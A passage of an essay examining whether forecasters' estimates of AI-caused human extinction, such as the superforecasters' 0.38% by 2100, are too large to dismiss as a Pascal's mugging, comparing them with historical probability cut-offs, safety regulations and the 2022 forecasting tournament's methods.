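# Whether even skeptics' estimates of AI catastrophe are too large to be Pascalian

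## The Pascal's mugging charge and the reply that the probability is not tiny

Some researchers believe that artificial intelligence could kill every human being, and many of them have estimated the probability. Critics often answer that this concern is a "Pascal's mugging", a case in which a minuscule probability seems to justify action only because the stakes are vast. Defenders usually reply that the probability is not minuscule. They cite skeptical forecasters who still put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at a few tenths of one percent. Whether that reply works depends partly on decision theory, the study of how to choose under uncertainty, and partly on how far anyone can trust a forecast of an event that has never happened.

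### How the mugging works

The puzzle depends on expected value. The expected value of an action is the sum of the values of its possible results, each multiplied by that result's probability. A one-in-ten chance of £100 has an expected value of £10, so by this rule it is worth paying £5 for it.

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky coined the name in a blog post, *Pascal's Mugging* (2007). The philosopher Nick Bostrom then gave the idea its best-known form: Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*, wrote a short dialogue between a stranger in a dark alley and the seventeenth-century mathematician Blaise Pascal. The stranger wants Pascal's wallet but has forgotten his gun, so he proposes a deal. If Pascal hands over the wallet tonight, the stranger will use magic tomorrow to give him extra days of happy life. The wallet holds 10 livres, which Pascal values at one happy day. Pascal puts the chance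 that the stranger can and will deliver at one in 10 quadrillion, or 10⁻¹⁶. The expected value of the deal then depends on how much the stranger promises:

- For 1,000 happy days, it is 1,000 × 10⁻¹⁶, a ten-trillionth of a day. Pascal should keep his wallet.
- For 10 quadrillion days, it is 10¹⁶ × 10⁻¹⁶, exactly one day. The deal is fair.
- For 1,000 quadrillion days, it is 10¹⁸ × 10⁻¹⁶, or 100 days, in return for a wallet worth one.

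The stranger makes the last offer, and Pascal, who has committed himself to maximizing expected value, pays up.

An obvious way out is to assign lower probabilities to larger promises. Pascal does this earlier in the dialogue, while they are still discussing money. He allows perhaps a one-in-1,000 chance that the stranger would come back with 100 livres and a much lower chance that he would come back with 20,000. If the probability always fell at least as fast as the promise rose, the expected value would never increase. Yudkowsky argued that it does not fall that fast under Solomonoff induction, one standard formal account of probability, in which the starting probability of a hypothesis halves with every extra bit in the shortest computer program that describes it. A very short program can describe a very large number. In Yudkowsky's notation, 3^^3 is 7,625,597,484,987, and 3^^^3 is a tower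 of exponents made of that many threes. Adding one more arrow takes only a few bits, so it lowers the probability modestly while multiplying the stake by a factor too large to write out. The stranger in his version wants five dollars and threatens to kill 3^^^^3 simulated people. Yudkowsky offered no solution, and wrote that he would sooner question his own grasp of rationality than pay.

Pascal's mugging closely resembles the older Pascal's wager, which recommends belief in God because even a small chance of infinite reward outweighs any finite loss. People can resist the wager by pointing to rival gods who would punish the same belief, or by distrusting arithmetic with infinities. The second objection fails against Bostrom's version, because the stranger insists that his powers are finite. Critics of concern about AI use the two names more or less interchangeably.

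A later version of the mugging, in Balfour's (2021) *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, is much closer to the dispute about AI. A stranger in a pub asks a descendant of Pascal for a pint of beer, on the grounds that the £2 will keep a vaccine factory running and so save humanity from a plague. The descendant puts the chance of the plague at one in a billion and the chance that the stranger is right about the beer at one in a million, which gives a combined chance of one in a quadrillion. Yet perhaps ten quadrillion people could still live on Earth over the next billion years, so the pint saves ten lives in expectation. The stakes in Bostrom's version depend on magic, but here they come from a large future population, which many arguments for preventing extinction also rely on.

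### The charge and the reply

The charge is nearly as old as the name. By 2009 Yudkowsky was already complaining, in *The Pascal's Wager Fallacy Fallacy*, that people cried "Pascal's Wager" at any argument with a large payoff. In April 2026 the novelist and technology critic Cory Doctorow applied the same label to an argument by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, in *A Pascal's Wager for AI Doomers*. As an argument, the charge runs roughly as follows:

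1. The case for making AI catastrophe a priority multiplies the probability of the catastrophe by an enormous stake.
2. **That probability is tiny.**
3. No stake, however large, makes it reasonable to let a tiny probability drive a decision.
4. So the case for making AI catastrophe a priority fails.

Philosophers dispute premise 3, but most people who meet the mugger come away accepting something like it. The public argument has mostly been about premise 2, and the common reply is an attack on it:

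1. A probability is Pascalian (so small that it seems unreasonable to let it drive a decision, whatever the stake) only if it lies far below the probabilities that people act on in ordinary life.
2. Even skeptical forecasters put the chance of AI extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, or about one in 263, which is not far below them.
3. So the probability is not Pascalian, and premise 2 of the charge is false.

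Even the low estimate, 0.38%, is not tiny. It is the median among superforecasters, generalists with a proven record of accurate short-range forecasts, in a 2022 tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran and later discussed in a post written with Rose Hadshar. Defenders could quote far higher figures. The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving, for example, wrote in TIME that the chance that everyone dies is about 50% (*We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, Irving 2026). But a critic can dismiss his estimate as a believer's. The 0.38% figure is harder to dismiss that way because it comes from people who mostly do not expect the disaster.

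Yudkowsky's 2009 post contains an early version of the reply, without the numbers. His main example was cryonics, the freezing of the dead in the hope of reviving them later. The critic notices that the payoff would be large, infers that the argument would work even if the probability were tiny, concludes that the probability is in fact tiny, and stops thinking about it. That conclusion does not follow. On Yudkowsky's account, Pascal's wager fails because its probability is minute and because equally minute chances point the other way, not because the prize is large. This seems right, but it only rules out a bad inference. The defender still has to supply an estimate, because high stakes do not imply a substantial probability.

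For the essay *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager*, Ozy Brennan asked people who work in AI safety how likely human extinction was within a decade. They gave answers such as 10%, 20% or 50%, and occasionally 99%, and nobody said one in a sextillion. Brennan's own reluctant guess was about 1%, which is roughly the share of Americans in jail or prison at any one time and a probability people can reason about without difficulty. Brennan concedes that the interviews are weak evidence about the true probability, since people who conclude that AI will kill everyone are the ones who take jobs trying to stop it. But the answers do show that these people are not relying on a tiny chance multiplied by a vast prize.

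The disagreement arises partly because people use "small" for very different probabilities. Issawiki's page *Pascal's mugging and AI safety*, which sets out the standard reply in three steps, begins by noting that some people call 1% very small, while the mugger's odds are something like one in 3^^^3. Yudkowsky's post *Being Half-Rational About Pascal's Wager is Even Worse* illustrates the problem with an exchange among physicists about nuclear chain reactions. Enrico Fermi had called them a remote possibility. When Isidor Rabi asked what he meant, Fermi said ten percent, and Rabi answered that ten percent is not remote if people may die of it.

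The reply does not dispute premise 1, which is true of some advocates and false of others. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026), who says he is unsure how worried to be, argues that if mathematicians could cut the probability of extinction by 0.1%, they would save over eight million lives in expectation. He counts only the roughly eight billion people now alive, so his argument uses no astronomical numbers. Bostrom's stranger can raise his promise whenever Pascal hesitates, but nobody can raise the number of people now alive, so the strength of Gowers's argument depends partly on the probability. A 0.38% chance that everyone dies amounts to about 30 million expected deaths, and a chance of one in 30 million to fewer than 300.

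If we count Balfour's ten quadrillion future people, even a probability of one in 30 million comes to more than 300 million expected lives. A critic can then fairly say that the argument depends on the size of the stake. A commenter on Brennan's essay argued that the tiny probability critics have in mind is the chance that septillions of people will ever exist, and that a high risk of early extinction makes that chance even smaller. Quoting 0.38% for extinction does not answer a critic who means this.

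The philosopher Elliott Thornley, in *Is voting a Pascal's mugging?* (2026), thinks that both the people who make the charge and the people who answer it with a high probability of doom are focusing on the wrong probability. On this view, the chance that your own action makes the difference matters in a mugging, rather than the chance of catastrophe.

### What the percentages measure

Forecasters have attached probabilities to at least three outcomes. *AI extinction* means AI causing human extinction, which the 2022 tournament defined as a fall to a few thousand survivors. *AI catastrophe*, in the Forecasting Research Institute's sense, means AI causing the death of more than 10% of people within five years. *Existential catastrophe* means extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. If a regime used AI to enslave humanity permanently but killed few people, that would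 be an existential catastrophe but neither of the others. A disaster that killed a billion people would be only an AI catastrophe if the survivors rebuilt.

One person can therefore consistently give three different numbers. Extinction is one form of existential catastrophe, so it can't be more probable, and someone who thinks AI might kill a tenth of humanity will usually think it much less likely that AI will kill nearly everyone. If one group gives 5% for existential catastrophe and another gives 0.38% for extinction, some of the gap may be disagreement about AI, but some of it is there because the groups are estimating different events. Comparing the two numbers directly overstates the disagreement by an unknown amount.

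The shorthand *p(doom)*, the probability that the catastrophe happens at all, does not show this difference. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, defines it as the probability that AI causes human extinction. Ronacher (2026), in *P(doom)*, reports a figure of 10 to 25% for Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, and describes it as the chance of "something bad happening". Even "x-risk", usually short for existential risk, means only extinction by AI in Gowers's post.

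A probability also needs a *time horizon*, the date by which the event must happen. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads research on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) at Anthropic, wrote that he put the chance of AI killing all humans at more than 10% within the next decade. Tom's Hardware's headline *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* kept the ten years. Shendruk quoted him correctly but a few lines later misstated the claim as 10% by 2030, and The Irish Times' headline *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026) gives the same date. If the risk were spread evenly over the decade, 10% in ten years would be only about 4% by the end of 2030.

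Dividing an ordinary probability into annual risks can make it look Pascalian. Spread evenly over the 78 years from 2022 to 2100, 0.38% is about one in 20,000 per year. Anyone who proposes a cut-off for negligible probabilities therefore has to say what period it covers.

Most of the figures in this debate are medians, or middle answers. Suppose five forecasters say 20%, 2%, 0.4%, 0.01% and one in a million. The median is 0.4%, while the average is about 4.5% because of the one high answer. A median limits the effect of such outliers, but it doesn't show how low the lowest answers are. When defenders say that "even skeptics" put AI extinction at 0.38%, they are citing a group's median, and about half the group gave that figure or a lower one.

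### A scale of probabilities

Five probabilities will come up repeatedly. The last column gives the number of heads in a row that would be about as likely with a fair coin.

| Percentage | One in N | Power of ten | Heads in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 in 20 | 5 × 10⁻² | 4 or 5 |
| 0.38% | 1 in 263 | 3.8 × 10⁻³ | 8 |
| 0.12% | 1 in 833 | 1.2 × 10⁻³ | almost 10 |
| 0.0001% | 1 in a million | 10⁻⁶ | 20 |
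| 0.0000033% | 1 in 30 million | 3.3 × 10⁻⁸ | 25 |

In surveys, AI researchers typically put the probability at 5%. Superforecasters gave a median of 0.38%, and a small group of invited skeptics gave a median of 0.12% for existential catastrophe by 2100. In *Most small probabilities aren't Pascalian*, Gregory Lewis considers one in a million as a possible cut-off for Pascalian probabilities and tests it against the case of voting in a large election. Members of the public have given answers around one in 30 million when researchers changed the format of the question.

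The superforecasters' and the invited skeptics' estimates differ by only a factor of three, though they are for different outcomes. The 0.38% estimate is 3,800 times one in a million, and one in a million is 10 billion times the probability of one in 10 quadrillion that Pascal gave the stranger.

The reply looks strong if 0.38% is a sound number and one in a million is about the right threshold below which a probability can reasonably be ignored, whatever the stake. Neither can be taken for granted. A median does not show how low the lowest estimates go, and a change of format can move the public's answers a long way. It is also unclear whether the reply is fair to critics who reject these numbers. Doctorow does not think that current techniques will lead to intelligence at all. The software engineer Jake Gold objects to quantifying the risk. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your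 AI existential risk vibes*, points out that nobody has ever observed an extinction caused by AI and that no field has a track record of predicting one.

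## How small a probability must be to count as Pascalian

The reply to the mugging charge assumes that Pascalian probabilities lie far below the ones people act on in ordinary life. To test that assumption, we need some idea of how small a probability must be to count as Pascalian. Mathematicians and philosophers have been proposing cut-offs for about three centuries, and the highest is roughly 30 trillion times the lowest.

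### Three centuries of cut-offs

The early proposals came from a gambling puzzle called the Petersburg game. A player tosses a coin until it lands heads. He wins one ducat if that happens on the first toss, two if on the second, four if on the third, and so on. Each of the game's infinitely many possible lengths adds half a ducat to the expected value, so the expected value is infinite, yet no sensible person would pay even 20 ducats to play.

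Nicolaus Bernoulli, who posed the original version of the St. Petersburg game in 1713, thought that people rightly treat very long games as impossible. Neugebauer (2010), in *Moral Impossibility in the Petersburg Paradox*, reports that Bernoulli's letters put the limit at 1/64. Under that rule, only the first five tosses count, and the game is worth two and a half ducats. The French mathematician Jean d'Alembert proposed a limit of 1/128. Neugebauer also asked people what they would pay for shortened versions, and found that allowing more than six tails in a row did not raise their offers. He concluded that they were ignoring outcomes with a probability of 1/64 or less. However, how people treat a modest cash prize may be a poor guide to how they should treat a danger.

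The naturalist Georges-Louis Leclerc de Buffon wanted a limit that applied to fears as well as hopes. His 1777 essay is available in English in *Georges-Louis Leclerc de Buffon's 'Essays on Moral Arithmetic'*, by Hey, Neugebauer and Pasca (2010). Buffon argued that the fear of death affects people more than any other fear, yet a healthy man of 56 does not fear dying within the next 24 hours, even though mortality tables put the odds against it at only 10,189 to 1. He concluded that a chance of one in 10,000 or less should count as zero in "all the games, the bets, the perils, the risks".

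Daniel Bernoulli, Nicolaus's cousin, wrote to Buffon that the tables include people who are already ill and do fear death. A healthy man's risk must be lower, so Bernoulli preferred a threshold of one in 100,000. Buffon allowed that the odds might be a little longer than 10,000 to 1 but saw no need for a threshold that low.

The historian Edward Gibbon made a more damaging objection. In *Memoirs of My Life and Writings* he attributed our calm about tomorrow to "thoughtlessness, rather than ... reflection". He asked whether we would be perfectly easy if a public lottery with 10,000 tickets were held to choose someone to die at once, and our name were on one of them. Buffon's inference works only if the man's calm is reasonable, and it is reasonable only over a very short period. A daily risk of one in 10,189 adds up to about 3.5% in a year, so a man of 56 would be foolish not to make a will.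 Death rates at that age have also fallen several-fold since Buffon's time, so the same reasoning would now give a lower threshold.

The Marquis de Condorcet, another French mathematician, set the threshold at one in 144,768. This was the difference between a 47-year-old man's chance of dying within a day and a 37-year-old's, which he thought would worry nobody. In 1939 the mathematician Émile Borel called events with a probability below one in a million impossible "on the human scale", and set far smaller limits for the Earth and the cosmos.

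The philosopher Bradley Monton revived the idea in 2019 in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, which argues for discounting very small probabilities to zero whatever the payoff. According to the philosopher Petra Kosonen in the interview *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities*, Monton's own cut-off is one in 2 quadrillion. He bases it on coin tosses, treating at least 50 tails in a row as something that will not happen.

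| Proposed by | Cut-off | Basis | 0.38% compared with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nicolaus Bernoulli | 1 in 64 | Price of a gamble | About a quarter |
| D'Alembert | 1 in 128 | Price of a gamble | About half |
| Buffon | 1 in 10,000 | Death within a day at 56 | 38 times |
| Daniel Bernoulli | 1 in 100,000 | The same, for a healthy man | 380 times |
| Condorcet | 1 in 144,768 | Difference between two daily risks | 550 times |
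| Borel | 1 in a million | Impossibility on the human scale | 3,800 times |
| Lewis | 1 in a million | Ordinary safety work | 3,800 times |
| Monton | 1 in 2 quadrillion | 50 tails in a row | 7.6 trillion times |

Monton's cut-off is so low that it barely handles the cases that motivate it. Bostrom's Pascal gave the stranger in the alley one chance in 10 quadrillion of keeping his promise, a fifth of the cut-off. Balfour's drinker put the chance that a pint would save humanity at one in a quadrillion, twice the cut-off, so it still counts. Anyone who finds both requests equally ridiculous needs a higher cut-off.

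### Lewis's argument from ordinary safety work

Gregory Lewis's essay *Most small probabilities aren't Pascalian* responds to people who put some risk at only one in 1,000, or one in 10,000, and conclude that working on it would mean falling for Pascal's wager. Lewis argues from the risks that people already spend money and effort to reduce. If a chance of that size were too small to act on whatever the stakes, much ordinary prudence would be the same kind of mistake as paying Pascal's mugger, and hardly anyone believes that. He concludes that a probability of one in a million or more is not Pascalian, and he calls this a very conservative place to put the line. He thinks one in ten billion plausibly is Pascalian and one in a hundred definitely isn't.

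Lewis's main example is aviation. He puts the rate of jet engine failure at about one per 400,000 flight hours, or a chance of between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000 on a typical flight. Airlines still use aircraft that can land on the remaining engine, train crews in simulators for the failure, and have pilots plan for it before each take-off. Lewis gives one in a million flights as a comfortable upper bound on the chance that an engine failure causes a fatal crash.

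He supports that bound by noting that the latest fatal examples he could find were from the 1990s, but there is a later one if we include propeller aircraft. In 2015 a TransAsia turboprop lost power in one engine, its crew shut down the other, and 43 people died. The bound still holds. Airlines operate more than 30 million flights a year, so a probability of one in a million would mean more than 30 such crashes annually.

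This arithmetic also shows a weakness in the example. Across the industry, a one-in-a-million chance per flight makes crashes nearly certain, so a regulator who requires simulator training prevents crashes that would otherwise happen every year. A critic could accept that and still ignore a one-in-a-million chance that arises only once. But people don't ignore such chances for themselves either. A passenger taking a single flight would object to a pilot who skipped the briefing. The US Department of Transportation values preventing one death at roughly $13 million when it assesses safety rules, so removing a one-in-a-million risk of death is worth about $13 rather than nothing.

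Lewis makes the same point about buildings, where he puts the rate of disaster at perhaps one per million structures per year or lower. EN 1990, the European standard for structural design, recommends targets for ordinary buildings that imply a similar chance of structural failure, about 1.3 in a million per year, though this figure comes from design calculations and not from counts of fallen buildings. People praise engineers and inspectors who work to that standard, even though any one inspection makes very little difference.

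Asteroid defence is the closest example to AI extinction because the catastrophe would happen once and threaten everyone. Lewis puts the chance of a "planet killer" at one in a million to one in ten million per century. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), gives one in a million per century for an existential catastrophe from an asteroid or comet, but only one in 150 million for an impact by an asteroid more than 10 kilometres across. Lewis's figure is therefore defensible, though it may be too high for the largest asteroids.

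The asteroid example is imperfect support for Lewis because asteroid defence exists mainly to stop asteroids smaller than planet killers. The US Congress has told NASA to find 90% of the near-Earth asteroids at least 140 metres across, which could devastate a region. NASA estimates that one of those hits Earth about every 20,000 years, or roughly a 0.5% chance per century. People may approve of the programme because it protects against those impacts. The example still supports Lewis to the extent that most people are glad someone is looking for the planet killers too.

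Kokotajlo's earlier essay *Tiny probabilities of vast utilities* (2018) makes a similar argument, using the examples of seatbelts, voting and safer nuclear reactors. He found it hard to construct a view that undermines mainstream efforts to protect the long-term future without also undermining these ordinary behaviours. He also thought it naive to say that preventing extinction should come before everything else even at a probability of one in a quadrillion.

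Lewis concedes that we may over-insure ourselves, that slightly laxer airline safety might be worth an extra disaster or two a year, and that the people who study asteroids perhaps should do something else. If so, he argues, these activities are unreasonable because their expected costs exceed their expected benefits, not because the probabilities are too small to count. I think this answer is right as far as it goes, but it weakens the appeal to common practice. If some of that practice is mistaken, a critic may say that we would have seen the mistake sooner by ignoring the small probabilities.

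He also claims only that a probability of one in a million is large enough not to be Pascalian, not that every smaller probability is Pascalian. He allows that 10⁻⁶⁰ may need different treatment. So a probability below one in a million doesn't by itself make a risk a Pascal's mugging. A few people think it is fine to act on even far smaller chances if the evidence for them is solid.

### Per century, per year or per hour

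Most of the proposed cut-offs don't come with a period attached, and the choice of period can change the verdict. The superforecasters' 0.38% by 2100 shrinks to roughly one in 20,000 when it is turned into a yearly risk. More exactly, if the chance p is the same in every year, the chance of getting through all 78 years is (1 − p)⁷⁸, which has to equal 0.9962, so p is about one in 20,500. Other periods work in the same way:

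| Period | 0.38% by 2100, spread evenly | Against 1 in 10,000 | Against 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 78 years | 1 in 263 | Above | Above |
| 10 years | 1 in 2,050 | Above | Above |
| 1 year | 1 in 20,500 | Below | Above |
| 1 day | 1 in 7.5 million | Below | Below |
| 1 hour | 1 in 180 million | Below | Below |

The same forecast therefore passes or fails both tests depending on the row. Kosonen uses this point to argue against simple rules that ignore improbable outcomes. An existential catastrophe caused by a pandemic between 13:00 and 14:00 on 4 January 2055 is very unlikely, and so is one in the following hour. Someone who ignored the risk in each hour would ignore the whole risk, however high it was. Kosonen says that ignoring a high overall risk for this reason would be mad, but that it is difficult to see how the simple rule avoids it. Ord's estimate for AI, a one-in-ten chance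 of existential catastrophe within a century, comes to about one in 9 million per hour.

Lewis recognises the problem in his own argument. Using rough British figures, he estimates that crossing a road once without looking carries about an 8-in-a-million chance of serious injury. (His figure of 2,000 injuries a year looks low. Official statistics for Great Britain show about 6,000 pedestrians killed or seriously injured annually, which would put the chance above 20 in a million.) Even on his lower figure, a person who crossed this way every day for 70 years would have nearly a one-in-five chance of serious injury. He therefore suggests changing his test to a risk of at least one in a million on at least one reasonable way of dividing it up.

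The revised test depends heavily on what counts as "reasonable". A one-in-a-billion annual risk adds up to about one in a million over a thousand years, and extinction from some cause is almost certain over a long enough period. So a threshold for the whole period of danger needs an end date, and 2100 is just the date the forecasting question used.

Extinction can happen only once, and dividing the century into years doesn't make it less likely, which favours judging the risk over the whole period. But most of our experience in deciding which risks to tolerate is with yearly risks, and governments and charities can reconsider their spending each year, which favours using the yearly risk. Spreading the risk evenly across the years is also only a convention. If all 0.38% fell within one dangerous decade, the risk would be about one in 2,600 in each of those years and zero in the others. A forecaster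 who expects the danger to come late should give a much lower figure for next year than one in 20,500.

Official safety limits are useful here because they do state a period. Britain's Health and Safety Executive set out limits for an individual's risk of death in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001):

- Above one in 1,000 per year, a risk to a worker is generally intolerable.
- Above one in 10,000 per year, a risk imposed on a member of the public is generally intolerable.
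- Below one in a million per year, a risk is broadly acceptable and does not usually call for further action.

AI extinction would kill everyone, so its yearly probability is also each person's yearly risk of dying from it. The superforecasters' median, one in 20,500, is about half the public limit and nearly 50 times the level at which the regulator would normally stop asking for improvements. Between those two levels, the regulator expects whoever creates the risk to keep reducing it until further reductions would cost far more than they are worth.

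These limits concern the death of one person. For a single accident at a major industrial site that kills 50 people or more, the Health and Safety Executive proposed treating an annual probability above one in 5,000 as intolerable. The annual equivalent of 0.38% is about a quarter of that, but the number of deaths would be about 160 million times larger. The regulator never meant its figure to cover extinction, and I wouldn't use it to set a limit for extinction. But it does show that regulators routinely consider probabilities as small as one in 5,000.

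Aviation rules use a much shorter period. American and European regulators expect any single kind of system failure that would destroy an airliner to occur less than about once in a billion flight hours. The hourly equivalent of 0.38% by 2100 is between five and six times that. (An airliner has many possible failures of this kind, so the total it may carry is higher.)

I think it is most defensible to compare risks over the same period. A 0.38% risk per century is thousands of times Lewis's figure for a planet-killing asteroid. Converted to a yearly risk, it is nearly 40 times the European target for a building. Converted to an hourly risk, it is only a few times the limit for one failure on an airliner. The risk is higher than the benchmark in each case, which supports the reply, but the margin shrinks from thousands of times to a few. People who quote "3,800 times one in a million" are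 using the most favourable comparison.

### Whether the reply needs an exact line

An exact cut-off is awkward even after everyone agrees on the period. Under a strict cut-off of one in a million, a project with a 1.01-in-a-million chance of saving a thousand people has some value, while a project with a 0.99-in-a-million chance of saving a billion has none. Yet the probabilities differ by only about 2%, and the second project could save a million times as many people. A tiny error in estimating either probability could change the ranking.

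In an early discussion of the Petersburg game, Nicolaus Bernoulli wrote to the mathematician Gabriel Cramer that valuing the game fairly required finding the point at which a probability ceases to count, but that "this very point is impossible to determine". He argued that we have little more reason to treat a chance of 1/100 as zero than a chance of 1/99. His uncle Jacob Bernoulli had wanted magistrates to fix a standard of practical certainty for the courts, perhaps 99/100 or 999/1000, so that judges could not favour one side. Such a convention is useful to a court, but it doesn't establish where reasonable concern ends.

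Rethink Priorities' report *An epistemic defense of rounding down* lists the choice of threshold first among the key objections to rounding small probabilities down to zero. According to the summary of Kosonen's working paper *Tiny probabilities and the value of the far future*, Monton responds that the threshold is "subjective within reason". Monton would call a threshold of one half irrational and some astronomically small threshold unreasonable, but people may differ within those bounds. Kosonen also finds it implausible that reason requires one particular number. The threshold may also be vague, just as no exact number of hairs makes a man bald.

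None of this defeats the reply, because we can know which side of a vague boundary a number is on without knowing exactly where the boundary is. A two-metre man is clearly tall, even though "tall" has no exact definition. If every serious proposal for a Pascalian threshold were far below 0.38%, defenders of the reply would not need to choose between them.

Two of the proposals in the first table are above 0.38%, but I don't think they are serious proposals for dangers to life. Nicolaus Bernoulli was looking for the fair price of a game, and d'Alembert was discussing whether to stake a fairly large sum on an unlikely win. Applied to death, a limit of 1/128 would permit Russian roulette with a 128-chamber revolver, whatever the reward for abstaining. Buffon used a limit of one in 1,000 for money and one in 10,000 for the fear of death, because that fear is so much stronger. A critic who uses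 the gambling limits against concern about AI would have to explain why they should apply to dangers to life.

Buffon's limit of one in 10,000 is harder to set aside, since he meant it for dangers. Over the period to 2100, 0.38% is 38 times his limit, and the invited skeptics' 0.12% is 12 times it. Per year, both fall below it, at about one in 20,500 and one in 65,000. The annual comparison matters less because Buffon based his limit on a risk that lasts one day, and ignoring a one-in-10,000 risk of death every day would mean ignoring a risk of over 3.5% each year. But applying his limit to annual risk is not absurd, and the reply to a critic who does so has to rest on Gibbon's objection or on official limits, rather than on agreement between all the proposals.

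There is no agreement on whether probabilities below about one in 10,000 are Pascalian. The public's estimate of one in 30 million for AI extinction is below the cut-offs of Buffon, Condorcet and Lewis, but about 67 million times Monton's. For anyone who sincerely holds an estimate that low, whether the risk is Pascalian depends on which cut-off they accept.

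## What superforecasters and invited skeptics have forecast

The 0.38% in the common reply comes from a single tournament in 2022, and the 0.12% sometimes cited beside it comes from a smaller project in 2023. The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies how to make better forecasts, ran both. If both figures are sound, the choice among the lower cut-offs hardly matters. Whether they are sound depends on who gave the answers, how they gave them, and how well the same people have forecast AI since.

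### How the tournament worked

The institute called the event the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. From June to October 2022, 169 people forecast short-term and long-term outcomes, including the chance that AI or nuclear weapons would wipe out humanity. They stopped updating their answers on 31 October, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

Published accounts disagree about how many participants were superforecasters. Hadshar counts 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, while Williams, in another post for the institute, counts 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Williams is almost certainly right, because Hadshar's own table lists 88 superforecasters who answered the questions on AI. The experts came from several fields, and only about 30 specialised in AI.

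The tournament had four stages. Participants first made forecasts alone, then joined teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. The organisers next merged these teams so that the two groups had to argue with each other. In the last stage, each team read another team's write-up and could revise its answers again. Every team kept a shared document with the best argument for its median forecast, the best arguments for higher and lower ones, and its members' remaining disagreements. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the organisers paid bonuses to people who wrote persuasive arguments and also predicted other participants' answers well.

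Organisers usually reward forecasters for accuracy once the outcome is known. One common rule, the Brier score, squares the difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it does not), so a lower score is better. Waiting for the outcome works badly for extinction. If humanity dies out, nobody can collect a prize, so forecasters earn the most by answering zero, whatever they believe.

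Human survival to 2100 would also be very weak evidence about who was right. A forecaster who said 0.38% would have a Brier score of 0.000014, and one who said 3% would have a score of 0.0009. Survival is only about 1.03 times as likely on the lower forecast as on the higher one, so a judge who began undecided between the two would end up 50.7% confident in the lower. Months before the tournament, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) argued in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that forecasting tournaments suit the subject poorly because feedback is slow and good short-term substitutes for the long-run outcome are hard to find.

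For the long-range questions, the organisers used *reciprocal scoring*, which judges participants against other people's forecasts because the outcome isn't yet known. Each participant gave a probability and also predicted the forecasts of the superforecasters and of the experts. Suppose a participant gives a 0.1% chance of human extinction from AI by 2100, and guesses 0.5% for the superforecasters and 2% for the experts. The organisers can compare her guesses with the actual medians, 0.38% and 3%, as soon as the tournament ends. The hope is that careful people who study the same evidence will end up near the truth, so participants can best predict their answers by working out the truth themselves.

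If a group shares a mistake, though, reciprocal scoring rewards whoever predicts the mistake. It also rewards predictions of other people's forecasts, whereas the 0.38% is a median of participants' own probabilities. The scoring therefore gave participants a reason to study the question but did not directly reward them for getting their own answer right. Hadshar reports some evidence that people who do well at reciprocal scoring also do well on short-range forecasts, but nobody yet knows whether the same holds over decades.

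### When the risk arrives

The AI experts gave higher medians than the superforecasters for every date and for both outcomes:

| Outcome | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI extinction | 88 superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| AI extinction | 29 AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| AI catastrophe | 88 superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI catastrophe | 30 AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |

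For extinction by 2100 the two groups differ by a factor of eight. For extinction by 2030 they differ by a factor of 200.

The superforecasters' figure for 2030 is exactly one in a million, the same as Lewis's conservative line. The match is probably a coincidence, since people who think an event is nearly impossible still have to write something down, and one in a million is a round number that comes readily to mind. But defenders quote these forecasters against the Pascal's mugging charge, and the forecasters' probability for this decade is right on that line.

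The medians also show that spreading 0.38% evenly over the century, which gives about one in 20,500 a year, misrepresents what the superforecasters expected. Subtracting one date's median from the next gives a rough idea of when they thought the danger would come. (It is only rough, because the middle answer for 2050 and the middle answer for 2100 may come from different people.)

| Period | Superforecasters, risk per year | AI experts, risk per year |
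|---|---|---|
| Late 2022 to 2030 | 1 in 8 million | 1 in 40,000 |
| 2031 to 2050 | 1 in 67,000 | 1 in 1,900 |
| 2051 to 2100 | 1 in 14,000 | 1 in 2,600 |

More than nine-tenths of the risk that the superforecasters estimate falls after 2050. Until 2030, their estimate of the yearly risk is one-eighth of the level that Britain's safety regulator considers broadly acceptable for one person's risk of death. After 2050, it is about 70% of the level that the regulator considers intolerable for members of the public.

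A critic can therefore use the superforecasters' own estimates to argue that nobody needs to worry about AI extinction this decade. The 0.38% estimate covers the whole century, so defenders who cite it must also assume that work done now can reduce a danger that mostly comes later. That assumption seems plausible because people are choosing AI's basic methods and rules now, but the tournament did not test it.

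The written arguments help explain why the extinction figures were so low. Teams that favoured low numbers doubted that sufficiently advanced AI would arrive in time, and pointed to the poor record of past predictions. They also argued that killing everyone would be extremely hard, because millions of people live in remote places, an AI would have little reason to go to the trouble of hunting them down, and people would defend themselves. The organisers counted an event as extinction only if fewer than 5,000 people survived, so a forecaster could expect something horrific and still give extinction a tiny probability.

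Superforecasters gave AI catastrophe a 2.13% chance by 2100, or about one in 47. That is above every cut-off that mathematicians and philosophers have proposed for ignoring small probabilities, including Nicolaus Bernoulli's 1/64. Such a catastrophe would kill at least a tenth of humanity, or 800 million people, so the forecast implies at least 17 million expected deaths. Critics who think extinction is too exotic to take seriously still have to address this forecast. Oddly, defenders quote it much less often than forecasts of extinction.

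Superforecasters put the chance of a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 at 4%, almost twice their figure for an AI catastrophe. But they put the chance of nuclear extinction at only 0.074%, about a fifth of their figure for AI extinction. Dividing the median for extinction by the median for catastrophe suggests they thought roughly one AI catastrophe in six would end in extinction, compared with one nuclear catastrophe in 54.

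### How much the figure depends on whom one counts

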